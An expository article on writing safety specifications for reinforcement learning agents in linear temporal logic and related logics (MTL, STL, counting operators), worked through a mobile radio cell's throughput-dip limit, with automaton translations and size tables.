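# Expressing safety specifications for learning agents in linear temporal logic

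## Learning agents, traces and the logic of 1977

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements about behaviour over time, such as "the two signals are never green together" or "every request is eventually answered". Each formula has an exact meaning, so a computer can check a record of behaviour against it. Computer scientists adopted the logic in 1977 to reason about programs that run indefinitely, especially operating systems. Since about 2014, researchers have applied it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Designers often find it easier to state a rule than to choose rewards that would make an agent follow it. Many safety rules also concern a stretch of time, which a reward for a single moment captures poorly.

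### States, actions and rewards

At each discrete step, a reinforcement learning agent observes the current state, chooses an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward from its environment. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Alechina and Logan's *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic* defines it by a finite set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each such transition, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever path led there. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. During learning, the agent does not know the probabilities or the rewards and has to discover them by acting.

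The agent tries to maximize the expected value of the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. Discounting makes early rewards worth more than late ones. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. A γ below 1 also keeps an endless sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

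For example, the operators of a radio cell in a mobile network might measure throughput once a second and count any reading below 50 Mbit/s as low. Every second, an agent picks one of two actions. "Share" lends capacity to another cell, gives a reward of 1, and makes the next reading low with probability 1/2. "Hold" gives a reward of 0, and the next reading is never low. The operators' dip requirement allows at most three low readings in a row. An MDP model of the cell needs only two states, low and not low, and starts in not low.

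The policy that always shares achieves the maximum discounted return, 10 at γ = 0.9. Under this policy, each reading is a fair coin toss, and four low readings in a row take 30 readings on average to appear. The chance of avoiding this for one minute is about 12%, and the chance of avoiding it forever is zero. An agent that learns from this reward alone will therefore break the operators' rule, and better learning makes this more certain.

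### Why a penalty for each step falls short

No fixed penalty for low readings makes the agent "share, but not for too long". If each low reading carries a penalty of c, sharing earns 1 − c/2 on average, whatever the current reading, because the current reading has no influence on the next one. The agent therefore always shares if c is below 2 and never shares if c is above 2. If c is exactly 2, every policy is equally good.

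A finer reward could penalize only a low reading that follows another low reading. With a penalty above 2, the best policy shares after a good reading and holds after every low one. This policy meets the dip requirement, but it never allows two lows in a row and shares in only two seconds out of three. The operators would prefer a policy that holds only after three straight lows, which shares in 14 seconds out of 15. That policy requires counting consecutive lows, but a reward that depends on one transition has the same value for the second low in a row and for the fourth, because both are transitions from "low" to "low".

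*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the same difficulty. An agent must go from a state s to a state t and then back to s. The right reward for a step depends on which leg of the trip the agent is on, so it can't be written as a function of state and action alone.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved the general result earlier, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). One way they define a task is as a set of acceptable policies, and they showed that for some environments and tasks, no reward makes exactly those policies optimal. In one of their examples, which has two states and two actions, the agent must choose each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies, which choose the same action in both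 states, are optimal too. In another example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, which can be any of them.

They also tested how common the problem is in small random environments, typically with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of policies and checked whether each set had a suitable reward. In nearly every setting, some sets had none. Designers don't choose policies at random, so the fractions are a poor guide to how often the problem arises in practice, but they do show that it isn't confined to contrived examples. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) covers whole families of tasks rather than single counterexamples. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward to express multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

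All of these results depend on the choice of state. If the cell's state also includes the number of lows in a row so far, an ordinary reward can penalize the fourth low and the problem disappears. In the grid, adding the last direction to the state has the same effect. A designer therefore needs a way to work out which part of the past the state must include. Including all of it is impractical because, as Abel and colleagues point out, rewards that depend on the full history suffer from the curse of dimensionality as the history grows. A logical formula helps because a program can translate it into an automaton, a finite-state machine that tracks only the history needed to evaluate the formula.

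The definition of a policy must also be broader. Alechina and Logan define a policy as a function of the current state, which is enough for plain reward maximisation. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) let a policy depend on the whole history of states and actions. The policy that holds after three lows needs this broader definition.

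### Pnueli's two operators, and two more

Temporal logic began in philosophy. Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, traces it to Arthur Prior, a philosopher interested in free will and foreknowledge, who in the 1950s extended ordinary logic with operators for "sometime in the future" and "sometime in the past". Pnueli (1977) brought it into computer science with *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Until then, most work on program correctness had dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop, so correctness was a relation between input and output. An operating system is not supposed to stop, and Pnueli proposed describing what such a program does as it runs. He reduced the main notions of correctness to two: invariance, meaning that a property holds throughout, and eventuality, meaning that one situation always eventually leads to another.

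Pnueli wrote these with two operators, G ("always") and F ("eventually"). An explicit clock variable would have let him express any dependence on time, but he rejected it as too powerful because it hid which features of time a proof used. The resulting limits bear directly on the radio cell. He set aside whether a system responds within 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds. He also set aside fairness, for example the rule that if user A asked for a resource before user B, B must not get it first.

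In 1980 Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi analysed fairness requirements in *On the temporal analysis of fairness* and concluded that the logic needed the operator U ("until"). Today's LTL also has X ("at the next step"). Vardi (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, lists both as later additions to the logic of 1977. With U and X, LTL can express exactly what first-order logic can express about the order of steps in a trace. That covers a great deal, but no LTL formula over "low" alone captures "every even-numbered reading is fine, and the odd ones may be anything".

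### What the operators mean

A formula starts from atomic propositions, yes-or-no facts about one step. The cell needs one, "low". A trace is the record, step by step, of which propositions are true. Here are eight seconds of the cell, with the agent's action at each step:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mbit/s | 72 | 41 | 63 | 48 | 37 | 44 | 58 | 81 |
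| low | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Action | share | share | share | share | share | hold | share | hold |

The actions earn a total of 6, or about 4.63 after discounting at 0.9. The dip at steps 3 to 5 uses up the operators' allowance exactly.

Formulas combine propositions with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), → ("implies") and the temporal operators. Their meaning is always relative to a step i of the trace, which plays the part of "now":

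- **X φ** holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- **φ U ψ** holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j, with j equal to i or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.
- **F φ** holds at step i if φ holds at step i or at some later step. It abbreviates "true U φ".
- **G φ** holds at step i if φ holds at step i and at every later step. It abbreviates ¬F¬φ.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

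One difficulty arises before any checking can start. LTL traces are infinite, as Alechina and Logan note, and eight readings are not; they mention a variant for finite traces that arguably suits learning in episodes better. To stay with the standard logic, suppose that the agent goes on holding after step 7, so that no later reading is low. Then every formula has a definite value:

| Formula | At step 0 | Reason |
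|---|---|---|
| X low | true | Step 1 is low. |
| X X low | false | Step 2 is not low. |
| F low | true | Step 1 is low, and one case is enough. |
| G ¬low | false | Step 1 is low, and one exception is enough. |
| ¬low U low | true | Step 1 is low, and step 0, the only step before it, is not. |
| low U ¬low | true | ¬low holds at step 0 already, so "low" need not hold at all. |
| G (low → F ¬low) | true | After the low at step 1 comes step 2; after those at 3, 4 and 5 comes step 6. |
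| F G ¬low | true | From step 6 on, no reading is low. |

The formula in the sixth row is true without any waiting, because "until" allows j to equal i. Evaluated at step 3, the same formula is true because the readings at steps 3, 4 and 5 are low and the one at step 6 is not. The last row depends entirely on the assumption about the future. If the agent instead shared forever after step 7, low readings would keep occurring with probability 1 and F G ¬low would be false, even though the eight recorded readings would be the same.

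Alechina and Logan use "until" to repair a well-known failure of reward design. In a simulated boat race, the agent earns a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The designers wanted it to complete laps of the course, but it learned to move back and forth on one tile. The repair includes the formula G(up → X(¬up U right)), which means that after touching the "up" tile, the boat must reach "right" before touching "up" again. Three similar formulas cover the rest of the lap. Moving back and forth on one tile now violates the specification. However, a boat that never touches any arrow tile satisfies all four formulas, because an implication is true whenever its condition is false, so the designer must also require the boat to set off.

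### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one must prove about a program into two types. A safety property is that something will not happen, and a liveness property is that something must happen. They are usually summarized as "something bad never happens" and "something good eventually happens". Of Pnueli's two notions from the same year, invariance is a safety property and eventuality is a liveness property.

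Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define a safety formula as one for which every violating trace begins with a bad prefix, a finite stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the formula. For G ¬low, the readings at steps 0 and 1 are already a bad prefix, since nothing that happens later removes the low reading at step 1. A liveness formula is one for which every finite stretch has some continuation that satisfies the formula. G(low → F ¬low), "every dip ends", is a liveness formula. A dip that has lasted an hour does not violate it, because the next reading may be a good one, so no monitor watching the running cell could ever report a violation.

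Some formulas combine safety and liveness. For example, "request U grant" requires that the request not lapse before the grant (safety) and that the grant eventually come (liveness).

Adding a numerical limit turns the liveness formula "every dip ends" into the safety formula "no dip lasts more than three readings". If the reading at step 6 had also been low, steps 0 to 6 would have been a bad prefix for the second formula, and a monitor could have raised the alarm at that step. Pnueli left such limits aside in 1977, but when time runs in discrete steps, X is enough to express them, since a formula can refer to the next reading, the one after it, and so on up to any fixed limit.

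With a safety formula, the designer no longer has to encode the rule in the reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues define the combined problem as finding the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose traces satisfy the formula with probability at least 1 − p, where p is the violation probability that the designer will tolerate. In the cell, sharing keeps its reward of 1 and the dip requirement is a separate constraint. Always sharing satisfies the formula with probability 0 over an unending run, so any p below 1 rules it out. Sharing until three lows in a row and then holding once satisfies it with probability 1, which is acceptable even at p = 0.

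## Writing a limited throughput dip as a formula

A simple way to arrive at the dip formula is to start from a rule that is too strict and loosen it. G ¬low forbids low readings altogether. G(low → X ¬low) tolerates them but demands a good reading right after each one, so two lows can never be adjacent. With ∨ standing for "or", G(low → X ¬low ∨ XX ¬low) gives each dip one more reading. A third alternative gives the operators' requirement:

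**G(low → X ¬low ∨ XX ¬low ∨ XXX ¬low)**

Whenever a reading is low, at least one of the next three must be good. In the cell's eight recorded seconds, the readings at steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 are low. Step 3 comes closest to violating the formula. Steps 4 and 5 are also low, so the formula is true at step 3 only because of the third alternative, the good reading at step 6.

The dip formula is equivalent to "never four lows in a row". Since a → b means ¬a ∨ b, the part inside G becomes ¬low ∨ X ¬low ∨ XX ¬low ∨ XXX ¬low, which is true when at least one of the current and next three readings is good. It is false only when all four are low, so the dip formula equals G ¬(low ∧ X low ∧ XX low ∧ XXX low).

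The two forms are equivalent on infinite traces because every step has a next step. In the finite-trace variant of LTL, X φ is false at the last step, whatever φ is, so the forms can differ. If an episode ends on a low reading, the first form is violated even when the dip is one reading long, but the second is not. The second form is therefore the safer choice for training in episodes.

The formula G(low → X ¬low ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ ¬low), where Xᵏ stands for k X's in a row, sets a limit of k low readings by forbidding k + 1 in a row. The usual error is to mix up k and k + 1. A designer who hears "at most three" may write out three lows and forbid them, as in G ¬(low ∧ X low ∧ XX low), which allows only two. A designer using the first form can make the same error by counting the current reading as the first of the three and stopping the alternatives at XX ¬low. The recorded trace breaks both of these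 incorrect formulas at step 3, although the operators accept it. Two test traces catch the error in either direction. A trace with exactly k lows between good readings must pass, and one with k + 1 must fail.

The formula also grows with the limit of k readings. Written with a separate alternative for each reading, it contains k(k + 1)/2 copies of X, or 1,830 for a limit of 60. Nesting the alternatives reduces this to k copies. For a limit of three, low → X(¬low ∨ X(¬low ∨ X ¬low)) has the same meaning as low → (X ¬low ∨ XX ¬low ∨ XXX ¬low).

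### Limits in seconds

X moves to the next reading, however far away that is. If the sampling rate rose from one reading a second to ten, the same formula would allow dips of less than half a second. Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, give "eventually visit region A in 10 minutes" as an example of what LTL cannot express. With one step per minute, LTL can express it as ten alternatives joined by "or", but it cannot refer to the clock itself.

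In 1990 Koymans proposed metric temporal logic (MTL), which attaches an interval of permitted delays to each temporal operator. Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues (2017), in *Timed Temporal Logics*, use the example G(problem → F≤5min repair), "a repair follows every problem within five minutes". The general operator is "until" with an interval J: ψ must come true after some delay that lies in J, and φ must hold at every moment in between. In MTL, a limit of four seconds on dips reads

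**G(low → F≤4s ¬low)**

and its length stays the same however often the operators take readings.

"Every moment in between" can mean two things, as Bouyer and colleagues show with a small example. A system stays in state a from time 0 until it jumps to state c at time 3.2. The formula F≤2 F c says that within two time units there is a moment from which c lies ahead. An observer who watches continuously finds it true, because c lies ahead at time 1, for example. An observer who looks only when something happens has no moment to check between 0 and 3.2, and since their "until" starts strictly after the present moment, they find the formula false. The cell's operators are closer to the second observer, because they see throughput only at the readings.

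MTL is also harder to reason about than LTL. No algorithm can decide, for every system model and MTL formula, whether the system satisfies the formula. Alur et al. made the logic decidable by banning single-point intervals, such as "exactly four seconds later". Checking formulas in this restricted logic still takes exponential memory in general, but polynomial memory is enough when every interval starts at zero and has an upper limit, as in the dip requirement.

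### What one reading a second guarantees

A limit in seconds and a formula about readings need a bridge between them, and Cheng, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarding Learning-based Control for Smart Energy Systems with Sampling Specifications*, built one for power grids. Their requirement is that no power line be overloaded for more than κ minutes, which in MTL is G(overload → F≤κ ¬overload). A learned controller reads the state of the grid only once every Δ minutes, with Δ shorter than κ. Let m be the number of whole sampling periods that fit into κ. Their LTL formula for the readings is

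**G(overload → ¬overload ∨ X ¬overload ∨ … ∨ Xᵐ⁻¹ ¬overload)**

The first alternative contradicts "overload" and so cannot hold, which means a good reading must come within m − 1 steps. Their lemma is that if the readings satisfy this formula, the line itself satisfies the requirement in clock time.

The formula allows m − 1 steps rather than the more obvious m, because an overload can begin just after a good reading, almost a full Δ before the first reading that detects it. The formula guarantees a good reading at most (m − 1)Δ after that detection, so the overload lasts less than mΔ, which is at most κ. An overload that begins and ends between two readings never appears in the trace, but it is shorter than Δ and therefore harmless.

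For the cell, κ is four seconds and Δ is one second, so m = 4 and the alternatives that matter are X, XX and XXX, which gives the dip formula. Three lows in a row mean a dip of less than four seconds. In the recorded trace, throughput was good at step 2, low at steps 3 to 5 and good again at step 6, so the dip lasted at least two seconds and less than four. If the operators had promised their customers a dip of at most three seconds, the lemma's formula would allow only two lows in a row.

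Any behaviour that satisfies the LTL formula meets the original requirement, but the formula also rejects some behaviour that the requirement accepts, as Cheng and colleagues point out in a footnote. For example, a throughput drop of 3.2 seconds is within the limit. A dip from 2.5 to 5.7 covers the readings at 3, 4 and 5 and passes, but a dip from 2.9 to 6.1 also covers the reading at 6 and fails. If dips start at random moments, one in five of this length fails. Only dips within one sampling period of the limit are at risk. Two readings a second would halve this range, but the formula would need seven alternatives instead of three. The range was wide on Cheng and colleagues' grid, where the limit was ten minutes and readings came every five. Each overloaded reading had to have a good one directly after it, so any overload longer than five minutes could fail.

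Because the LTL formula is too strict, it gives a useful bound on probability. Every run that satisfies it also satisfies the MTL formula, so the probability of satisfying the LTL formula is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the MTL formula. Cheng and colleagues estimated such a bound, 0.8912, for a simulated grid.

The lemma doesn't apply to every formula. For G ¬blackout ("no blackout ever"), a short blackout could fall between two readings, so Cheng and colleagues have to assume that every blackout lasts longer than κ, which is longer than Δ. The dip formula avoids this problem because it allows short dips.

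The lemma also assumes that each reading gives the state at one instant. A throughput meter may instead count the bits delivered during the past second. A good reading then means only that throughput reached 50 Mbit/s at some moment in that second, so three low readings between two good ones could come from a dip of almost five seconds.

### How close a dip comes to the limit

LTL and MTL treat readings of 49 and 0 alike, since both are low. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which works on the measured values. Its atomic statements are inequalities such as x ≥ 50, where x is the throughput in Mbit/s. With the interval counted in readings, the dip requirement becomes G F≤3 (x ≥ 50), which means that at least one of any four consecutive readings is at least 50.

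Besides a verdict, STL has a score, usually known as robustness. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, list the rules. The inequality x ≥ 50 scores x − 50, "not" reverses the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. It follows that F takes the largest score in its interval and G the smallest. A positive total means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative one means that it doesn't. For the recorded trace:

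| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 50 | 22 | −9 | 13 | −2 | −13 | −6 | 8 | 31 |
| Best of this reading and the next three | 22 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 31 | ≥ 31 | ≥ 31 | ≥ 31 |

G takes the minimum of the last row, which is 8 as long as later readings produce no lower value. The 8 comes from step 6, where a reading of 58 ended the longer dip. Measurement errors of less than 8 Mbit/s could not change the verdict. If the reading at step 6 had been 49, the score would have been −1.

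This number reflects only the best reading in the worst group of four, so it doesn't measure how bad a dip was. If the readings at steps 3 to 5 had all been 0 instead of 48, 37 and 44, the score would still be 8. A designer who cares about depth has to add a clause for it, such as G(x ≥ 20). The score also depends on several readings at once, so it isn't a function of the current state. For that reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) don't use it directly as a reward in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*.

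### Three lows, one good reading, forever

Even a correctly written dip formula may leave out most of what the operators want. A trace that repeats three lows and one good reading forever satisfies it, though throughput is low 75% of the time. The agent in the cell can't reliably produce this pattern, because sharing makes the next reading low only half the time. Under the policy that holds only after three straight lows, 47% of readings (7 in 15) are low. If an agent had an action that always caused a low reading and always earned reward, its best policy would produce exactly the 75% pattern.

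One remedy is to require a recovery period. The formula

**G(low ∧ X ¬low → XX ¬low ∧ … ∧ X¹⁰ ¬low)**

applies at the last low of each dip and demands that the next ten readings all be good. Together with the dip formula, it allows at most three lows in any thirteen readings, so in the long run at most 3/13 of readings (23%) are low. Shorter stretches can look worse. Three lows, ten good readings and three more lows make 6 out of 16.

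The recovery clause reduces sharing because after every dip, even one lasting a single reading, the agent has to hold for nine more seconds. The best policy that never breaks either clause shares in 14 seconds out of 51, compared with 14 out of 15 without the recovery clause. Low readings fall from 47% to 14%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the operators lose from a low reading, which the formula doesn't specify.

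The combination of a duration limit and a minimum gap is an old one. Hansen and Zhou's *Duration Calculus* uses it for a gas burner that may leak unburned gas when the flame fails. The safety requirement is that in any interval of at least a minute, gas leaks for at most one twentieth of the time. The design has two simpler rules that together imply this requirement. No leak lasts longer than one second, and at least thirty seconds separate any two leaks. The worst case is a 63-second interval that starts and ends with a leak and has another in the middle, so gas leaks for 3/63, or 1/21, of the time, just under the limit. Hansen and Zhou derive their rules from the share of leak time that ventilation can handle, whereas the operators of the cell start with a limit on single dips and have no stated share.

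Chen, Lin and colleagues turned the same pair of ideas into a definition of resilience. Their motivating case is a self-driving car that should stay in its lane. "Always in the lane" is too strict, since a neighbouring vehicle may crowd the car out for a moment. What matters is that it returns quickly and then stays. For any requirement φ, they write ¬φ U≤α G<β φ: φ may fail for at most α steps, and must then hold for β steps. For the cell, with φ as ¬low, α = 3 and β = 10, this gives

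**G(low → low U≤3 G<10 ¬low)**

which is equivalent to the dip formula plus the recovery clause.

Their score is a pair of numbers, the time to spare before the recovery deadline and the time by which the good spell exceeds its minimum. The one-reading dip at step 1 of the recorded trace scores (2, −9) because recovery came two readings early but the good spell lasted one reading instead of ten. They rank pairs that meet both limits above pairs that don't, so (1, 1) beats (−2, 3). Otherwise, if neither pair is better in both respects, as with (2, 5) and (3, 3), they keep both. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, also from 2022, uses the same pair to choose control actions.

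The "low →" at the front of the cell's formula is essential. Chen, Lin and colleagues also apply their expression at every step, with a plain G in front, and say this enforces the requirement for each recovery. Under their definitions, it is much stricter. The expression holds at a good reading only if that reading starts a run of ten good ones. The tenth must then start another such run, and so on, so a low reading could never follow a good one. Finite records also distort the result. In their simulation, a delivery drone stayed below its height limit of 120 metres for the whole 130-second flight, but the every-step version still gave it a durability score of −4 because no flight time remained at the last instant.

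Replacing "until" with F in the formula lets throughput flicker before it recovers. An example in a later paper by Maler and Ničković requires a signal to drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300. The matching formula for the cell is G(low → F≤3 G<10 ¬low). It accepts the sequence low, good, low, followed by ten good readings, because the lasting recovery starts within three readings of the first low. The "until" version rejects this sequence because the first recovery didn't last. Both versions limit lows to 3/13 of readings in the long run, so the choice depends on whether the operators mind the flicker.

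### Counting lows in a window

Another way to limit the share of lows is to count them directly, for example "at most two lows in any five readings". Lamport's *Hybrid Systems in TLA+* (1993) uses a similar rule in clock time for the gas burner, limiting leaks to a total of 4 seconds within any period of up to 30 seconds. He uses a separate timer for each possible starting moment of the period. He considers the rule somewhat artificial, because the natural requirement is a limit on the concentration of gas. He also specifies that limit and sketches a proof that the 4-in-30 rule implies it. For the cell, the natural quantity might be how much video a customer's phone has left to play, with a count of lows as a stand-in.

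LTL has no operator for counting, but a limit over a fixed number of readings can be written as a list of forbidden combinations. "At most two in any five" means that no three of the five are low. Five readings contain ten triples, so the formula is G applied to the conjunction of ten negated triples: ¬(low ∧ X low ∧ XX low), ¬(low ∧ X low ∧ XXX low), and so on. Four of the ten leave out the current reading, and G already covers them from a later step, so only the other six are needed. The recorded trace breaks the rule at step 4, with lows at steps 1, 3 and 4.

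This rule is stricter than the dip requirement about single dips, since it forbids three lows in a row, and looser than the recovery clause about the total, since it lets 40% of readings be low. "At most three in any thirteen" would keep the three-reading dip and match the 3/13 share. It would also accept one isolated low in every five readings, which the recovery clause rejects. The price is the length of the formula:

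| Requirement | Longest dip | Largest long-run share of lows | Mentions of "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dip formula | 3 | 75% | 4 |
| Dip formula and ten good readings after each dip | 3 | 23% | 15 |
| At most two lows in any five | 2 | 40% | 18 |
| At most three lows in any thirteen | 3 | 23% | 880 |

For "at most 15 lows in any 60 readings", the full list has about 150 trillion combinations. A program can avoid writing them all out because "at least k lows in the next n readings" splits into two smaller conditions of the same kind, depending on whether the current reading is low. If the program defines each condition only once, it needs fewer than a thousand definitions.

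Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add a counting operator C to STL. C holds if a formula is true for at least a given number of steps in a window. "At most two low readings in any five" becomes "always, at least three good readings among this one and the next four", and the formula stays the same length for any window. They argue that neither STL nor any other temporal logic they know of can express such requirements. This is too strong for the sampled signals they use, as the ten triples show. In practice, C makes formulas much shorter. Their main example is an electrical standard, IEEE 1547-2018, which lets a power source push the voltage above 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total in any minute. At one sample every 0.1 milliseconds, that is 16 samples out of 600,000.

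The published formula for this rule repeats the off-by-one error. It requires at least 600,000 − 16 samples below the threshold in a window from step 0 to step 600,000. That window has 600,001 samples, so the formula allows 17 high samples instead of 16. One extra sample hardly matters in a minute of voltage data, but it would matter in the cell's short window. A window from step 0 to step 5 has six readings, so "at least three good" would allow three lows instead of two.

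The operator also has a score, which for three good readings out of five is the third-largest margin in the window. The worst window in the recorded trace is steps 1 to 5, with readings of 41, 63, 48, 37 and 44 Mbit/s. The third-highest reading is 44, so the trace misses the requirement by 6 Mbit/s.

### Why an average is no substitute

A minimum on average throughput would be simpler to specify, but it can allow long outages. Suppose an operator requires an average of at least 50 Mbit/s over ten readings. Six readings of 100 followed by four of 0 average 60 and pass. The four lows in a row break the dip requirement, and a customer on a call would have had no service for about four seconds. Longer windows allow longer outages. If the cell delivers 100 Mbit/s when it works, a 30-second outage still meets the minimum when throughput is averaged over one minute.

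The dip formula, in turn, does not guarantee a high average throughput. Readings of 0, 0, 0 and 55 Mbit/s, repeated forever, satisfy it but average less than 14 Mbit/s. Neither requirement implies the other, so operators who care about the volume of data and the length of interruptions need both.

Averaging over many runs has the same flaw as averaging over time. A policy could earn a high expected STL score from a few runs with large margins while breaking the requirement in many others. Bozkurt and colleagues maximise the probability that a run satisfies the formula and use the expected STL score only for evaluation.

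AvSTL, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues distinguish from their own logic, is one of the logics that build averages into their operators. In plain LTL, a designer can get the same effect by having a program compute the average of the last ten readings and supply "average below 50" as a second atomic proposition, next to "low". The same method works for counts and keeps the formula short. However, part of the requirement is then in the program, so anyone who checks the specification also has to check the program, including the length of its window.

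## From formula to automaton, 1986 to 2014

A person can check one recorded trace against the dip formula by hand in a few minutes, but checking every trace a system could produce needs another method. Vardi and Wolper (1986) supplied one in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*. For any temporal formula, a program can construct an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula, so questions about formulas can be answered by analyzing finite graphs.

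In the lecture slides *Model Checking for LTL*, Könighofer describes a checker that negates the formula, builds an automaton for the negation, turns the system into an automaton, and combines the two into one that accepts only traces both accept. If the combined automaton accepts nothing, the system satisfies the formula. Otherwise, there is a counterexample consisting of a finite stretch followed by a loop that repeats forever. The running time grows linearly with the size of the system and exponentially with the length of the formula. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes this as reasonable because specifications are usually short. Negating the formula first adds only one symbol, whereas building its automaton first and then complementing it can add a second exponential.

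### The dip automaton

In the standard translation, each state of the automaton represents what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. The dip formula is small enough to translate by hand. After a first low reading, at least one of the next three must be good, which is ¬low ∨ X ¬low ∨ XX ¬low evaluated at the next step. A second low in a row leaves ¬low ∨ X ¬low, a third leaves only ¬low, and a fourth violates the formula. Each new low also starts its own three-reading deadline, but the first low's deadline expires sooner, and a good reading that meets it also meets the later ones.

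| State | What must still happen | After a good reading | After a low reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a good reading among the next three | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | a good reading among the next two | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | a good reading next | 0 | violated |
| violated | too late | violated | violated |

The state is the number of lows in a row so far. On the recorded trace the automaton passes through 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 0, and at step 5 it is one low reading away from a violation. A limit of k readings takes k + 2 states, so a limit of 60 takes 62. No smaller automaton works, because each state is a different number of lows away from breaking the rule.

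A finite stretch of the trace is a bad prefix exactly when it takes the automaton to "violated". Such an automaton exists for every safety formula, and a designer can often recognise a safety formula by its syntax. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, cite a result by Sistla that any formula whose only temporal operators are G and X is a safety formula, provided that "not" applies only to atomic propositions. The dip formula, the recovery clause and the limits on lows in a window all have this form or are easy to rewrite in it.

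Safety formulas are also easier to check. For a general formula, the checker has to look for a loop that the system could repeat forever, and Kupferman and Vardi say this search is often infeasible on large systems. For a safety formula, it only has to check whether the system can reach "violated". The counterexample is then a finite record, such as four low readings and the actions before them, which an engineer can read in full.

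### How large the automaton gets

Limiting the number of lows in a window takes far more states than limiting the length of a single dip. Under "at most two lows in any five readings", a low reading breaks the rule if the second most recent low before it came at most four readings earlier, so the automaton has to track how long ago each of the last two lows occurred. In general, the smallest automaton for "at most m lows in any w readings" has one state for each way of choosing m positions out of w, plus a "violated" state. The dip requirement is the special case of at most three lows in any four readings, which takes 4 + 1 states.

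| Requirement | States |
|---|---|
| Dip formula | 5 |
| At most two lows in any five | 11 |
| Dip formula and ten good readings after each dip | 14 |
| At most three lows in any thirteen | 287 |
| At most 15 lows in any 60 | about 53 trillion |

Sharing definitions keeps the formula for the last requirement short, but it doesn't shrink the automaton, which has to store when the recent lows occurred.

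Vardi's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic* shows the cause with a simple example, restated here for the cell. The automaton must accept every finite record in which the tenth reading from the end was low. A nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states and accepts if any choice succeeds, needs only 11 states. On any low reading, it can start checking that exactly nine more follow. A deterministic automaton has only one next state for each reading. Since the record could end after any reading, it has to store whether each of the last ten was low, which takes 1,024 states.

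In the worst case, the size of the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Kupferman and Vardi prove this with a rule that the n-bit code after the first marker in the trace must not have appeared before. An automaton that recognises every bad prefix must store which codes have appeared. There are 16 four-bit codes, which form 65,536 possible sets, and five-bit codes form more than four billion. The length of the formula grows only with the square of n.

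Such formulas are rare in practice, and Kupferman and Vardi offer a way around them. For verification, it is enough to have an automaton that detects at least one bad prefix of every violating trace, though perhaps not the earliest. For what they call natural safety formulas, building this automaton is no harder than building the one for a general check. But it may report a violation late. For example, G(¬low ∨ (X low ∧ X ¬low)) is equivalent to G ¬low, since no reading is both low and not low. The first low reading already violates the formula, but an automaton built directly from the longer version reaches the contradiction one reading later. This delay matters little to an engineer checking a design, but in a learning problem it would attribute the violation to the wrong action.

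### Requirements without bad prefixes

The formula G(low → F ¬low), "every dip ends", has no bad prefixes, so its automaton can't have a "violated" state. It needs only two states, one for "the last reading was good" and one for "the last reading was low", but it uses a different rule for accepting a trace.

Vardi pictures a green light that is on whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. For a finite trace, the light must be on at the end. An infinite trace has no end, and the light must come on infinitely often. An automaton with this second rule is a Büchi automaton. Rabin automata have a stricter rule: the run must visit one set of states infinitely often and another only finitely often. The same two states give three different requirements:

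| Accept if | Type of trace | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| the last state is "good" | finite | every dip ends |
| the run visits "good" infinitely often (Büchi) | infinite | every dip ends |
| the run visits "good" infinitely often and "low" only finitely often (Rabin) | infinite | F G ¬low, no more lows from some point on |

The first row uses the finite-trace variant of LTL, in which "every dip ends" means only that the last reading is good, so an ordinary finite automaton can decide it. The verdict depends on where the episode stops. The recorded trace fails if it stops at step 5 and passes if it stops at step 6.

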